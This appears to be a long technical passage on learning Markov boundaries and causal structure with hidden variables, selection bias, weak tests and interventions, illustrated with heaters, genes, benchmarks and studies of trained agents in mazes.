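The two heaters become X ↔ Y, the two coins become A – B, and a two-headed edge joins every pair of thermometer readings. An analyst reads independences off the graph using m-separation, which is d-separation with a broader definition of a collider. A variable is a collider on a path if both of its edges on that path have arrowheads pointing at it, whether the edges are one-headed or two-headed.

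Arrows in these graphs are easy to misread. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, describe a gene-expression study in which researchers grow cells for several generations before measuring them. Genes A and B both affect how well a cell survives, so the measured cells are a selected sample. An unmeasured regulator affects both B and C. None of the three genes affects another. By the rules above, the ancestral graph is

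A – B → C.

The arrow is there because B affects survival and C does not, and B has no effect on C. In the data, A and C are dependent but become independent once B is held fixed, as they would in the chain A → B → C. A program that assumed no hidden causes and no selection could therefore conclude that A affects C through B. The boundary of B is {A, C}, although its causal neighbourhood among the recorded genes is empty.

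Hidden causes can mislead in the same way without selection. Suppose the room temperature affects a thermostat's sensor, the sensor affects the circuit, and an unrecorded supply voltage affects both the sensor and the circuit. The heater is disconnected, so nothing feeds back to the room. If the sensor is not held fixed, the room and the circuit are dependent through it. The sensor is also a collider between the room and the voltage, so holding it fixed opens the path through the voltage. The room and the circuit are dependent either way, so the graph has an arrow from room to circuit, although the room affects the circuit only through the sensor.

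If every direct effect equals 1 and all sources of variation are equally large, the correlation between room and circuit given the sensor is −0.32, which corresponds to about 0.08 bits of information. An analyst using the log who treated the sensor as the passive boundary and the room as the environment would count these 0.08 bits as infiltration from the room. The leak is real, but it comes from the voltage.

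### The boundary in an ancestral graph

In an ancestral graph, the parents of a variable are those with arrows into it, and its children are those it has arrows into. Its district is the set of variables that it can reach along two-headed edges alone. Earlier work had described Markov boundaries in the presence of hidden causes, and Li, Zhang and colleagues extend the description to selection. If the data are faithful to the graph, the boundary of X consists of:

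- its parents, children and undirected neighbours;
- the other parents of its children;
- the other members of its district, and the districts of its children;
- the parents of every variable in these districts.

Each of these variables is either joined to X directly or connected to it by a path on which every variable in between is a collider. Conditioning on the whole boundary opens such a path, so the boundary must also include the variable at the far end.

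Consider three houses in a row with heaters on timers. For each house, the log records the timer, the heater's output, how far the window is open, and the room temperature. The timer affects the heater, and the heater and window affect the room. The log omits the gas pressure, which affects heaters 1 and 2, the electricity supply, which affects heaters 2 and 3, and sunshine, which warms rooms 1 and 2. In the ancestral graph, heater 1 ↔ heater 2 ↔ heater 3 and room 1 ↔ room 2, while the other edges are ordinary arrows. The boundary of heater 1 is:

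| Part of the description | Variables |
|---|---|
| Parents | timer 1 |
| Children | room 1 |
| Undirected neighbours | none |
| Other parents of its children | window 1 |
| Its district | heater 2, heater 3 |
| District of its child | room 2 |
| Parents of these districts | timer 2, timer 3, window 2 |

Heater 1's causal neighbourhood among the recorded variables is timer 1, room 1 and window 1. Its Markov boundary has nine members and leaves out only window 3 and room 3. Even timer 3, two houses away, helps predict heater 1. If timer 3 is on and heater 3 is weak, the electricity supply is probably low. If heater 2 is working well despite the low supply, the gas pressure is probably high, so heater 1 is probably working well too.

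The boundary is still well defined, and a program can still learn it. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the recorded data are faithful to the ancestral graph, total conditioning keeps exactly the variables described above. Greedy search also works, because the composition property holds under m-separation. If a set separates the target from each of two variables, it also separates the target from the pair. Given enough data, both procedures would return the nine variables in the table, but neither would show that only three of them are causally related to heater 1.

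### What the data leave open

Several ancestral graphs can imply the same independences, so data alone determine the graph only up to an equivalence class. A partial ancestral graph represents the whole class. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead or is plain if all the graphs in the class agree on it, and has a circle if they differ.

If A and B are the only measured variables and they are dependent, the partial graph is A o–o B. According to Spirtes and colleagues, A may affect B, B may affect A, a hidden variable may affect both, or both may affect selection. Conditional independence cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

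More variables can help a great deal. The four variables in the test chamber follow a pattern that Spirtes and colleagues analyse. The switch and button are independent, and the later temperature is independent of both once the heater is held fixed. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a circle at each end.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent given some set of others. This leaves edges only from the heater to the switch, the button and the later temperature.
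3. The switch and button were independent without holding the heater fixed, so the heater must be a collider between them. Put arrowheads at the heater on both edges.
4. The switch and later temperature were independent only with the heater held fixed, so the heater is not a collider between them. The edge from the switch already has an arrowhead at the heater, so the edge to the later temperature must be an arrow out of the heater.

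The result is switch o→ heater, button o→ heater, and heater → later temperature. This means that the heater affects the later temperature, even if there are hidden causes or selection, and that the heater does not affect the switch. But the circle leaves open whether the switch affects the heater or only shares a hidden cause with it. In an agent boundary, this is the link between decision and action. Flipping the switch by hand would settle the question.

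Sometimes the data are enough to show that something is hidden. Suppose a log from the three houses contains only timer 1, heater 1, heater 2 and timer 2. The heaters are dependent, but timer 1 is independent of everything in house 2, and timer 2 is independent of everything in house 1. If heater 1 affected heater 2, timer 1 would affect it too. Under faithfulness, no causal graph over the four recorded variables fits, and Spirtes and colleagues show that neither heater can affect the other, even if there is also selection. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) explains why these problems need ancestral graphs with a similar example, in which the two outer variables are independent given either of the middle ones but dependent given both.

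*Finding Latent Causes in Causal Networks*, a 2008 paper by Pellet and Elisseeff, calls the assumption of no hidden common causes untestable. That is slightly too strong, since data from the timers can refute the assumption for the heaters. But data can't confirm it, because without the timers, a hidden cause and a direct effect would look the same.

A partial ancestral graph can be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, extend Pearl's causal calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from data, to these graphs. Their algorithm finds every effect that the graph determines despite selection. Neither FCI nor a boundary search tries to recover the hidden variables themselves, which requires further assumptions about how those variables influence the measurements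 (*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, 2026). For the thermometer, such assumptions might be that a single temperature underlies all the readings and that it changes smoothly.

### FCI and its faster relatives

FCI is slower than PC. To separate two variables, PC needs to hold fixed only variables with an edge to one of them. With hidden causes, separating them may require holding fixed variables with no edge to either, so FCI runs a second round of tests on larger sets. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if no variable has more than a few edges. In 1995, Spirtes and colleagues could often run it on up to 100 variables when the true graph had few edges.

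Later algorithms reduce the number of tests. RFCI (Really Fast Causal Inference) skips some of them, so its output lacks some of the information in FCI's. L-MARVEL repeatedly finds a variable it can safely remove and continues with the rest. Like FCI, both learn a graph of every recorded variable, which is more than someone interested in one variable's surroundings needs.

### Learning a boundary directly

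Gao and Ji made an early attempt to learn a single boundary with hidden causes in 2016, but *Learning LWF Chain Graphs* (Javidian, Valtorta and Jamshidi, 2020) notes that their method is not guaranteed to find all the hidden causes. *Mining Markov Blankets Without Causal Sufficiency* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm called M3B. *Fast Markov Blanket Discovery Without Causal Sufficiency* (Jeronymo and Maciel) describes M3B as the first algorithm to learn the boundary directly without assuming that every common cause is in the data, and proposes a faster successor. According to the survey *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), M3B is slow because it searches exhaustively through subsets of the variables it has provisionally linked to the target. M3B also does not handle selection or identify which members of the boundary are causes.

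LoCaLS, the algorithm that Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, does both. It first finds the target's boundary with total conditioning, then runs a method such as FCI on only the target and its boundary. Some results are unreliable, because separating two members of the boundary may require a variable outside it. But if any set separates the target from a member of its boundary, a set within the boundary does too. LoCaLS therefore keeps the edges at the target and the collider patterns that involve it, and discards the rest. It repeats this for other variables that might help resolve the remaining circles at the target, and stops when no circles remain or no other variable could help. With perfect independence tests, its results for the target match those of a search over the whole graph.

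Li, Zhang and colleagues tested LoCaLS on simulated linear systems of 20 to 200 variables, with 5% of the variables hidden, 5% determining selection, and 1,000 records per system. It recovered the edges around the target about as accurately as the global methods or more so, and clearly more accurately than local methods that ignore hidden causes or selection. At 200 variables it needed about 980 tests, compared with 17,000 for L-MARVEL and 25,000 for FCI. Every method became less accurate as the share of hidden or selection variables rose to 20%. All direct effects had coefficients between 0.5 and 1 in size, so the simulations did not include the weak effects that real systems are likely to have.

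For a test on real data, they used measurements of melanoma cells in which other researchers had also altered 249 genes one at a time. LoCaLS saw only the unaltered cells. The score is the share of its definite causal claims about a target gene that the experiments supported, meaning that altering the supposed cause significantly changed the target's activity. The comparison includes GraN-LCS, a local method that assumes no hidden causes and no selection:

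| Target gene | Condition of the cells | LoCaLS | L-MARVEL | GraN-LCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2M | grown with T cells | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| B2M | treated with interferon | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| B2M | control | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| HLA-A | grown with T cells | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| HLA-A | treated with interferon | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| HLA-A | control | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CD59 | grown with T cells | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
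| CD59 | treated with interferon | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CD59 | control | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LoCaLS scored highest in eight of the nine rows. For B2M in cells grown with T cells, it took 13 seconds, while L-MARVEL took nearly half an hour. T cells kill melanoma cells, so the cells measured in that condition were probably a sample of survivors, the kind of data LoCaLS is meant for.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Indirect effects count as successes, and causes that a method missed don't affect the scores. There is also no baseline for how often a gene picked at random would pass, and with thousands of cells even small changes can be statistically significant. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are probably based on only a few claims.

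Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran LoCaLS on 33 genes of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, measured under 118 conditions. Most of the edges it found were within known chemical pathways. Many were two-headed, which suggests that regulators outside the 33 genes drive much of the correlation. No experiments were available to check this.

### Splitting the problem

LoCaLS saves work by considering only one target. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiCoLa, which learns the whole graph but uses Markov boundaries to divide the task into smaller problems. It first finds each variable's boundary and connects the variable to every member. It then looks for a small set C whose removal splits this network into two parts, A and B. Because A and B are independent given C, DiCoLa can learn the graph over A and C separately from the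 graph over B and C, and split each of these problems again if possible. When it merges the two results, it keeps an edge between two members of C only if both results have it.

In one example with eight recorded variables and two hidden ones, DiCoLa splits the problem into two problems of four variables and two of two. FCI's worst-case complexity for n variables is proportional to n²2ⁿ, which is 16,384 for the full problem and 544 for the four small ones combined. The merged graph is correct if the method that solves the small problems is correct. In simulations, DiCoLa reduced the number of tests for all five algorithms its developers combined it with, including FCI, RFCI and L-MARVEL, and mostly matched or improved their accuracy. DiCoLa assumes there is no selection.

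The savings depend on small boundaries and shrink as the graph becomes denser. A hidden state is the worst case for both methods because it puts every thermometer reading in every other reading's boundary. DiCoLa then finds no set that splits the readings, and LoCaLS has to search all of them at once.

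## When there is too little data

The failures described so far would persist with unlimited data. Real logs are finite, so conditional independence tests can also give wrong answers. The last premise of the inference from data to boundary is that every such test gives the right answer, and Averin and colleagues call this premise arguably the most fragile one in practice.

A conditional independence test assumes independence unless the data contradict it strongly enough. At the usual 5% level, the test wrongly reports dependence in 5% of the cases where there is none. No similar limit applies to missing a real dependence, which may happen nearly every time if the log is short or the dependence is weak.

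A program includes a variable in the boundary when a test detects a dependence, and leaves it out when the test detects none. So the claim that the sensor, heater and button separate the switch from everything else rests on tests that detected no dependence, and tests on a log of only ten records would also detect none. Weaker data give smaller boundaries, which make the separation look cleaner, and with no records every boundary would be empty.

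### What a test can detect

For normally distributed variables, the standard test is Fisher's z. It estimates the partial correlation r, which is the correlation between two variables when others are held fixed. It reports dependence at the 5% level if

√(n − k − 3) · |artanh r| > 1.96,

where n is the number of records and k the number of variables held fixed. For small r, artanh r is almost equal to r, so the threshold is about 1.96/√(n − k − 3).

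Suppose a log has 1,000 records of 200 variables. Total conditioning then holds 198 variables fixed in each test, and an estimated partial correlation must exceed about 0.07 to count as a dependence. The chance of detecting a real one depends on its strength:

| True partial correlation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.07 | 51% |
| 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.15 | 99% |

The threshold rises to 0.19 with 300 records and to 0.57 with 210. With 201, the formula is undefined, so the test cannot be run.

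Testing many variables also produces false members. If the target had no connection to any of the other 199 variables, about ten of them would still pass at the 5% level. An analyst can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 0.13 and makes even one false member unlikely. But the chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.10 then falls from 81% to 21%. Averin and colleagues report that most programs apply no correction and treat the significance level as a setting to tune. Some programs, including a version of IAMB, instead limit the expected share of false members among those they report.

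A proposed boundary may also pass a separate test for each environment variable and still leak, because many weak dependences can add up. Suppose a hundred independent environment variables each have a correlation of 0.03 with an agent's next state once the agent's boundary is held fixed. With 1,000 records, a test has about one chance in six of detecting any one of them. Together they account for 9% of the variance in the next state that the boundary leaves unexplained, which is a leak of 0.07 bits. A single test of all hundred variables would detect this leak more than 99% of the time.

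For categorical data, a conditional independence test compares records that match on every variable held fixed. Holding k binary variables fixed splits the records into 2ᵏ groups. With five variables, 1,000 records fall into 32 groups of about 31. A dependence must then be about four times stronger for a G² test to detect it half the time (0.011 bits, compared with 0.003 when nothing is held fixed). With ten variables there are 1,024 groups, and about 380 records have a group to themselves, so they provide no evidence for or against dependence.

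When groups are sparse, a test can miss even a perfect dependence. Suppose two variables are exact copies of one fair coin, and a program tests them while holding ten unrelated coins fixed. With 1,000 records, the G² statistic comes to about 510, but the textbook threshold for 1,024 groups is about 1,100, so the test treats the copies as independent. A program can avoid this mistake by setting the threshold from only the groups in which both variables vary.

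### No test works for every distribution

Fisher's z assumes normal distributions, and an analyst who doubts that assumption might want a test that makes none. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this kind exists for continuous variables. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are. Then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

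The proof hides one variable inside another:

1. Start with X and Y that are dependent given Z, and a test that detects this in, say, 60% of samples.
2. Round X and Z, and write the digits of X at the far end of Z. If Z is 21.3847 and X is 0.62, the new Z is 21.38470000062.
3. The new Z reveals X completely, so Y adds no information about X. In the new distribution, X and Y are independent given Z.
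4. Apart from the rounding, which can be as fine as necessary, the numbers in the sample have changed by less than a billionth. The test's results hardly change, so it still reports dependence in about 60% of samples, and now it is wrong.

Any test that can detect a dependence therefore exceeds its 5% limit for some other distribution. The full proof adds a little noise to keep every variable continuous. It also chooses among many ways to hide X, so that it covers tests that react to tiny changes in the digits.

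Testing whether X and Y are independent is much easier when nothing is held fixed. An analyst can shuffle the values of Y, which destroys any dependence, and compare the real data with the shuffled data. This also works when Z takes only a few values, because the analyst can shuffle Y among records with the same Z. Any recorded Z takes finitely many values, because instruments record a limited number of digits, but a sensor logged to four decimal places rarely repeats a reading, so most groups would contain a single record.

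Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) says the theorem helps explain why existing tests produce too many false positives. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) says that hidden dependence does not seem to explain the frequent failures of popular tests. The researchers studied a widely used family of tests based on kernels (functions that measure how similar two values are) and found that false positives come mainly from errors in estimating how X and Y depend on Z. The choice of kernel for Z also matters, because a kernel that makes the test more sensitive tends to add false positives.

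A simulation by Shah and Peters supports He and colleagues' explanation. X and Y each equal the same wavy function of Z plus independent noise, so they are independent given Z. The test first estimates the function from the data and subtracts it. If the waves are too narrow to estimate accurately, part of the function remains in both variables. If the estimate misses the waves entirely, X and Y appear to have a partial correlation of about 0.22. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records, Shah and Peters found waves narrow enough to raise the false positive rate above 5%. More data let the test handle narrower waves, but at any sample size some waves are too narrow for it. The theorem implies that any fix must limit how complicated the function can be.

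### Assumptions that restore power

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the main kinds of assumption that make testing possible again:

- The data follow a known family of distributions, such as the normal.
- The analyst knows, or can accurately estimate, how X is distributed for each value of Z.
- The dependence on Z has a restricted shape.
- The distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z, so that records with similar values of Z are nearly interchangeable, and the analyst can shuffle X among them.

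*Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) proves that if an analyst knows how X depends on Z, a test can detect any given dependence with a probability that approaches 1 as the log grows. The analyst knows this if a random number generator chose the values of X, but rarely knows it for an ordinary log.

Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure (GCM), a test whose assumption is easier to judge. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each record, and checks whether the products average to zero. Under some milder conditions, the false positive rate approaches its nominal level if the product of the two estimated functions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, this roughly means that each mean squared error must be well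 below 0.01. To decide whether to trust the test, analysts mainly have to judge how well a regression method predicts, which they have more experience doing.

The GCM misses dependences that average to zero. Let T again be the exclusive-or of two fair coins with 10% errors, and test T against the first coin with the second held fixed. The products average +0.2 when the second coin lands tails and −0.2 when it lands heads, so they average zero overall. Total conditioning found both coins when its tests were perfect, but with this test it would find neither, however long the log is. Shah and Peters suggest applying the GCM to functions of X and Z chosen in advance. Here, reversing the sign of the first coin whenever the second lands heads would reveal the dependence.

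### How much of parameter space is nearly unfaithful

The theorem about hidden digits concerns false positives. Tests can also miss real dependences, and how often they do depends on how many of those dependences are weak. Exact cancellations have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a smooth distribution, but near-cancellations may still be common. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) worked out how common they are in linear systems with normal noise.

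A stricter condition, strong faithfulness, requires every partial correlation that the causal graph allows to be nonzero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. Exactly unfaithful systems lie on surfaces in the space of possible parameters. The systems that violate strong faithfulness fill layers around those surfaces, and unlike the surfaces, the layers have volume. A graph of three variables, all linked to each other, has six such surfaces, and the number grows quickly with the size of the graph.

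Uhler and colleagues generated random systems of ten variables, each with two neighbours on average, and drew every coefficient evenly between −1 and 1. The share of systems with at least one real dependence below the threshold was:

| Threshold λ | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

By the earlier arithmetic, it takes about four million records to detect a correlation of 0.001 half the time.

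For trees, which have only one route between any two variables, they prove that the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)ᵖ⁻¹, where p is the number of variables. This bound is the chance that at least one of the p − 1 coefficients lands within λ of zero. With 100 variables and a threshold of 0.07, the bound is 99.9%. Requiring every coefficient to be large helps a great deal in trees, but hardly at all in graphs with many routes between the same variables, where large effects can still nearly cancel.

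These results are less discouraging for a single boundary than for a whole graph. With ten variables, strong faithfulness covers 11,520 statements, but a target's boundary depends on only nine of them. In the earlier three-variable system, where X affects Y and Z and Y affects Z, X's boundary depends on two. If the three coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then in about 17% of systems at least one of X's two links has a partial correlation below 0.07 in absolute value, the threshold for 800 records. With that many records, a test on such a system would more likely than not miss a real neighbour.

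Coefficients in nature need not be spread evenly between −1 and 1. Uhler and colleagues note that the shares would be higher if coefficients clustered near zero and lower if they clustered near the extremes. According to an older result they cite, the PC algorithm finds the right graph for any one faithful system given enough data, apart from link directions the data leave open, but no single sample size is enough for all faithful systems.

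### How errors compound in greedy search

Each test in a greedy search depends on which variables the earlier tests admitted, so one mistake can cause others. Suppose a room's temperature has variance 1, and two thermometers each read the temperature plus an independent error of variance 1. A display shows the sum of the two readings plus an error of variance 0.1. The temperature's Markov boundary consists of the two thermometers, since the display gives no further information about the temperature once both readings are known.

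Greedy search adds the display first because it combines both thermometers' readings and so provides 0.77 bits about the temperature, while each thermometer provides 0.5. Once the display is in the set, each thermometer's partial correlation with the temperature falls from 0.71 to 0.04. The threshold for 1,000 records is 0.06, so in about half of all samples the search stops and returns only the display.

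This result contains two errors: real members drop out, as the thermometers did, which statisticians call swamping, and an outsider stays in, which they call masking. The pruning phase cannot remove the display, because the display still gives information about the temperature when the thermometers are missing. Total conditioning would get this case right. With the display and the other thermometer held fixed, each thermometer has a partial correlation of 0.17 with the temperature, which a test on 1,000 records would almost always detect.

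Categorical data make the problem worse, because every outsider that enters the set divides the records into more groups. ALARM, a standard test network of 37 variables, models patient monitoring in intensive care. In one run with 5,000 records, IAMB searched for a three-member boundary and admitted three outsiders before one real member. By then the groups were so sparse that the tests for the other two members gave p-values of essentially 1, although both dependences were real. Pruning removed only one of the outsiders. IAMB found the exact boundary for 8 of the 37 variables. A variant that checks each candidate against the other candidates before admitting it found the exact boundary for 21.

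Missed dependences can also look like redundancy. In the thermometer example, the two thermometers together provide 0.023 bits about the temperature once the display is known, about twenty times as much as either alone. A test of the pair would nearly always detect this with 1,000 records, but with 100 it would fail about two times in three. A program that lists all boundaries would then often report the display and the pair of thermometers as separate boundaries, although the temperature has only one. More data would remove this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity between a sensor and its exact copy.

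### A benchmark with 1,000 records

Wan and colleagues' SCM3K benchmark shows how these errors combine. It has 3,450 synthetic prediction tasks, each with 1,000 records and 40 to 1,000 candidate variables (features). A random causal graph generates each task, so the target's true boundary is known. The relationships range from linear with normal noise to nonlinear with noise that varies in size.

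Wan and colleagues ran Grow-Shrink, a local method called HITON-MB, and GES, which searches for the whole graph that best fits the data. They scored each result by precision, the share of reported members that are real, and recall, the share of real members that the method reports. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. The averages for the two local methods were:

| Features | Grow-Shrink precision | Grow-Shrink recall | Grow-Shrink F1 | HITON-MB precision | HITON-MB recall | HITON-MB F1 |
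|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.844 | 0.691 | 0.737 | 0.764 | 0.432 | 0.523 |
| 80 | 0.820 | 0.585 | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 0.711 | 0.610 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.180 | 0.253 |
| 200 | 0.570 | 0.752 | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.485 | 0.588 |

GES finished 9.4% of its tasks within the time limit at 80 features and none at 100. The local methods reached at most about 200 features.

HITON-MB had higher precision than recall at every size, so its boundaries were mostly too small. Grow-Shrink had the same bias up to 100 features, but at 200 it included more false members than it missed real ones. For a true boundary of 15 variables, its averages at 200 features would mean that it found about 11 real members, missed 4 and included 8 or 9 false ones.

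Recall improved at 200 features, probably because the graphs became sparser. In tasks with up to 100 features, any two variables had a 20% or 40% chance of a direct link, so many boundaries had dozens of members. With 200 or more features, the chance was 4% or less. The scores for the smaller tasks are therefore better evidence about dense systems than about small ones.

Wan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error reduces prediction accuracy. They removed real members from the true boundary or added false ones, then trained prediction models on the resulting sets of variables. Removing a real member reduced accuracy more than adding a false one in every combination they report. For linear regression, this is because a false member adds only one more coefficient to estimate, which raises the expected squared error by about 1/n of the noise variance, where n is the sample size.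 That increase shrinks as data accumulate, but more data cannot restore the information lost by leaving out a real member.

The same reasoning shows that the 5% level is too strict for prediction. With 1,000 records, a variable improves a linear prediction if its partial correlation with the target is above about 0.03, but it passes the test only above 0.06. A boundary search will therefore usually discard some variables that would have helped. For someone who wants to protect an agent, missing a true member is probably also worse than including a false one, because it leaves a way to affect the agent unguarded rather than leading to an unnecessary precaution.

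The estimated boundaries were least useful to the strongest prediction methods. Training on the true boundary instead of every feature cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 12% for TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables. At 200 features, training on Grow-Shrink's estimated boundaries beat training on every feature in 98.9% of tasks for ridge regression, but in only 37.4% for TabPFN. With HITON-MB's boundaries, the figure for TabPFN was 1.1%.

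### Newer tests

Many logs mix continuous and categorical variables. The usual shortcut is to sort continuous values into bins and use a categorical test, but binning can create dependences that are absent from the original variables. Suppose X and Y each equal a normal variable Z plus independent noise of the same variance as Z. They are independent given Z. If Z is recorded only as above or below its average, X and Y keep a correlation of 0.27 within each half. A test would therefore correctly reject independence given the binned Z, and a program would add an unnecessary variable to the boundary.

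Averin and colleagues review several recent tests that address this or other weaknesses:

- Discretization-aware tests model the effect of binning on the result.
- Nearest-neighbour tests estimate conditional mutual information from how close records are to one another. Newer versions handle mixed data without binning, but they need large samples and become unreliable as more variables are held fixed.
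- Double machine learning extends the idea behind the GCM. It fits the prediction models on one part of the data and computes the errors on another, so that overfitting does not distort the result.
- Diffusion-based tests train a generative model of the full conditional distribution. They can in principle detect any kind of dependence, but they need large samples and a lot of computation.
- E-CIT splits the data into subsets, runs an existing test on each, and combines the p-values. The running time of an exact kernel test grows with the cube of the number of records, so 20 subsets of 500 take about 400 times less work than one test on 10,000 records.

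None of these eliminates the loss of power as more variables are held fixed. Averin and colleagues advise analysts with small samples to limit that number or to use local methods such as boundary searches. Total conditioning cannot limit the number, because it holds every other variable fixed. Software also lags behind the research. None of the seven libraries that Averin and colleagues compared includes a test based on machine learning, and the GCM is available only as a separate package.

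## What interventions can recover

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows that watching agents may not reveal what drives them. In one example, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor, and at every step both move left or right at the same time. One chooses its direction at random, and the other copies it, except that 10% of the time the imitator acts at random. Any log of their moves is equally likely whether red copies blue or blue copies red, so an analyst who starts at even odds stays there however long the log is.

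Pushing red to the left helps show whether blue imitates red or leads it. If blue imitates red, it will probably go left too, but if it leads, it is equally likely to go either way. In Déletang and colleagues' model, the probability that blue leads falls from 50% to 36% if blue goes left, and rises to 82% if blue goes right. Seeing blue go left once is weak evidence that it imitates red, because a leading blue would go left half the time. If blue went the same way as red after each of six pushes, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 3%.

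Pushing red is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the causal graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable and keeps every arrow out of it. An experiment can therefore show what the variable affects. However, it hides what affects the variable, as Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*.

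### Failures that an experiment repairs

Hidden common causes are the easiest case for interventions. When two neighbouring heaters both follow the unrecorded weather, switching one on and off at random removes the dependence between them. Likewise, if an experimenter sets the thermostat's sensor reading at random, the unrecorded supply voltage no longer affects it, and the apparent infiltration from the room disappears.

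Separating a cause from its exact copy requires randomising the copy. If B copies coin A, randomising A leaves the two boundaries tied because B still copies it, whereas randomising B breaks the tie because the target still depends on A and not on B. An experimenter who doesn't know which variable is the copy has to try both.

Déletang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on two trained agents. Each agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the side the pill was on, and agent B in mazes with every combination. In mazes where floor and pill matched, both agents found the pill at least 98% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A only about half the time, because it was following the floor.

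Fixed functions cause trouble by removing variation, which an intervention can restore. In the test chamber, flipping the switch by hand, whatever the sensor reads, shows that the heater follows the switch and rules out the possibility that the heater is wired to the sensor and the switch is only an indicator. If a leak was hidden because an environment bit always matched the sensor bit, randomising the environment bit reveals the full bit of infiltration.

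In another of Déletang and colleagues' mazes, a cue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. One agent has an internal memory. The other has none, so it walks along one wall or the other depending on the cue, and its position stores the information. In an ordinary log, the cue almost completely determines the position of both agents, and both turn the right way at least 97% of the time. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall halfway along, the agent with an internal memory still turned the right way 99.6% of the time, while the other did so at most 11% of the time. The second agent's memory is its position, which a log would probably list as part of the environment.

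Recovering a neighbour hidden by cancellation requires a well-chosen experiment. In the X, Y, Z example, where the dependence between X and Y vanished once Z was held fixed, randomising X leaves its boundary at {Z}, because the cancellation does not depend on how much X varies. Randomising X does show that X affects Y, which rules out the rival system in which Z causes both. Randomising Z removes the collider, so X's boundary in that experiment is {Y}. Combining this result with the boundary from the ordinary log recovers both neighbours.

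Regulators become detectable in the same way when someone interferes with them. If an experimenter replaced the output of the heater that offset the weather with random values of the same variance as the weather, the correlation between heater output and room temperature would rise from about 0.01 to 0.58, which about twenty records would be enough to detect. If Kennaway's simulated controller were given a constant false perception above its reference value, its output would fall steadily, making the link between perception and output obvious.

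### Failures that survive an experiment

Changing one variable at a time can miss a real cause. When T is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, with a 10% chance of error, forcing either coin alone to heads or tails leaves T's average unchanged, so neither coin seems to matter. If the experimenter also holds the second coin fixed, turning over the first changes the probability that T is 1 from 10% to 90%, or from 90% to 10%.

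The controller that follows the majority of three sensors is a more realistic case. While all three agree, tampering with any one of them doesn't change its output, so someone who tested each sensor in turn would conclude that the controller uses none of them. Tampering with two at once would show that it does use them. Testing every pair of 20 variables is still manageable, since there are only 190 pairs, but 20 binary variables have over a million joint settings.

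Experiments also cannot locate variables that nobody recorded. Suppose the weather affects an agent only through a second sensor that is missing from the log. If an experimenter varied the weather and held every other recorded variable fixed except the agent's next state, the agent would respond. It could respond the same way if the weather bypassed its senses altogether, so the experiment would establish a real effect but not whether the weather bypasses the boundary or the log is missing part of it.

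Selection is harder to repair, because it often happens before the experiment starts. Drug trials usually enrol patients who already have the disease, and app companies test new features on existing users. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial that enrols only people with Alzheimer's disease. Blood glucose and hearing are independent in the population, but both contribute to the disease. Each is spread evenly between 1 and 2 on some scale, and people enter the trial only if their two values add up to at least 3. A treatment then lowers glucose.

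Analysts often infer the direction of a causal link from what an intervention leaves unchanged. If glucose affected hearing, changing glucose would change the overall distribution of hearing, but not the distribution among people with the same glucose level. If hearing affected glucose, changing glucose would leave the overall distribution of hearing unchanged, but would change the distribution at a given glucose level. The second pattern appears in the trial, although neither variable affects the other. Untreated patients with a glucose of 1.25 have hearing between 1.75 and 2, but patients whose glucose the treatment lowered from 1.75 to 1.25 can have hearing as low as 1.25. The doctor therefore wrongly concludes that hearing affects glucose.

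If a treatment set each patient's glucose to a random level, glucose and hearing would be independent among the treated patients. A boundary search on only those patients would correctly leave hearing out of glucose's boundary, but a search on the untreated patients would still include it.

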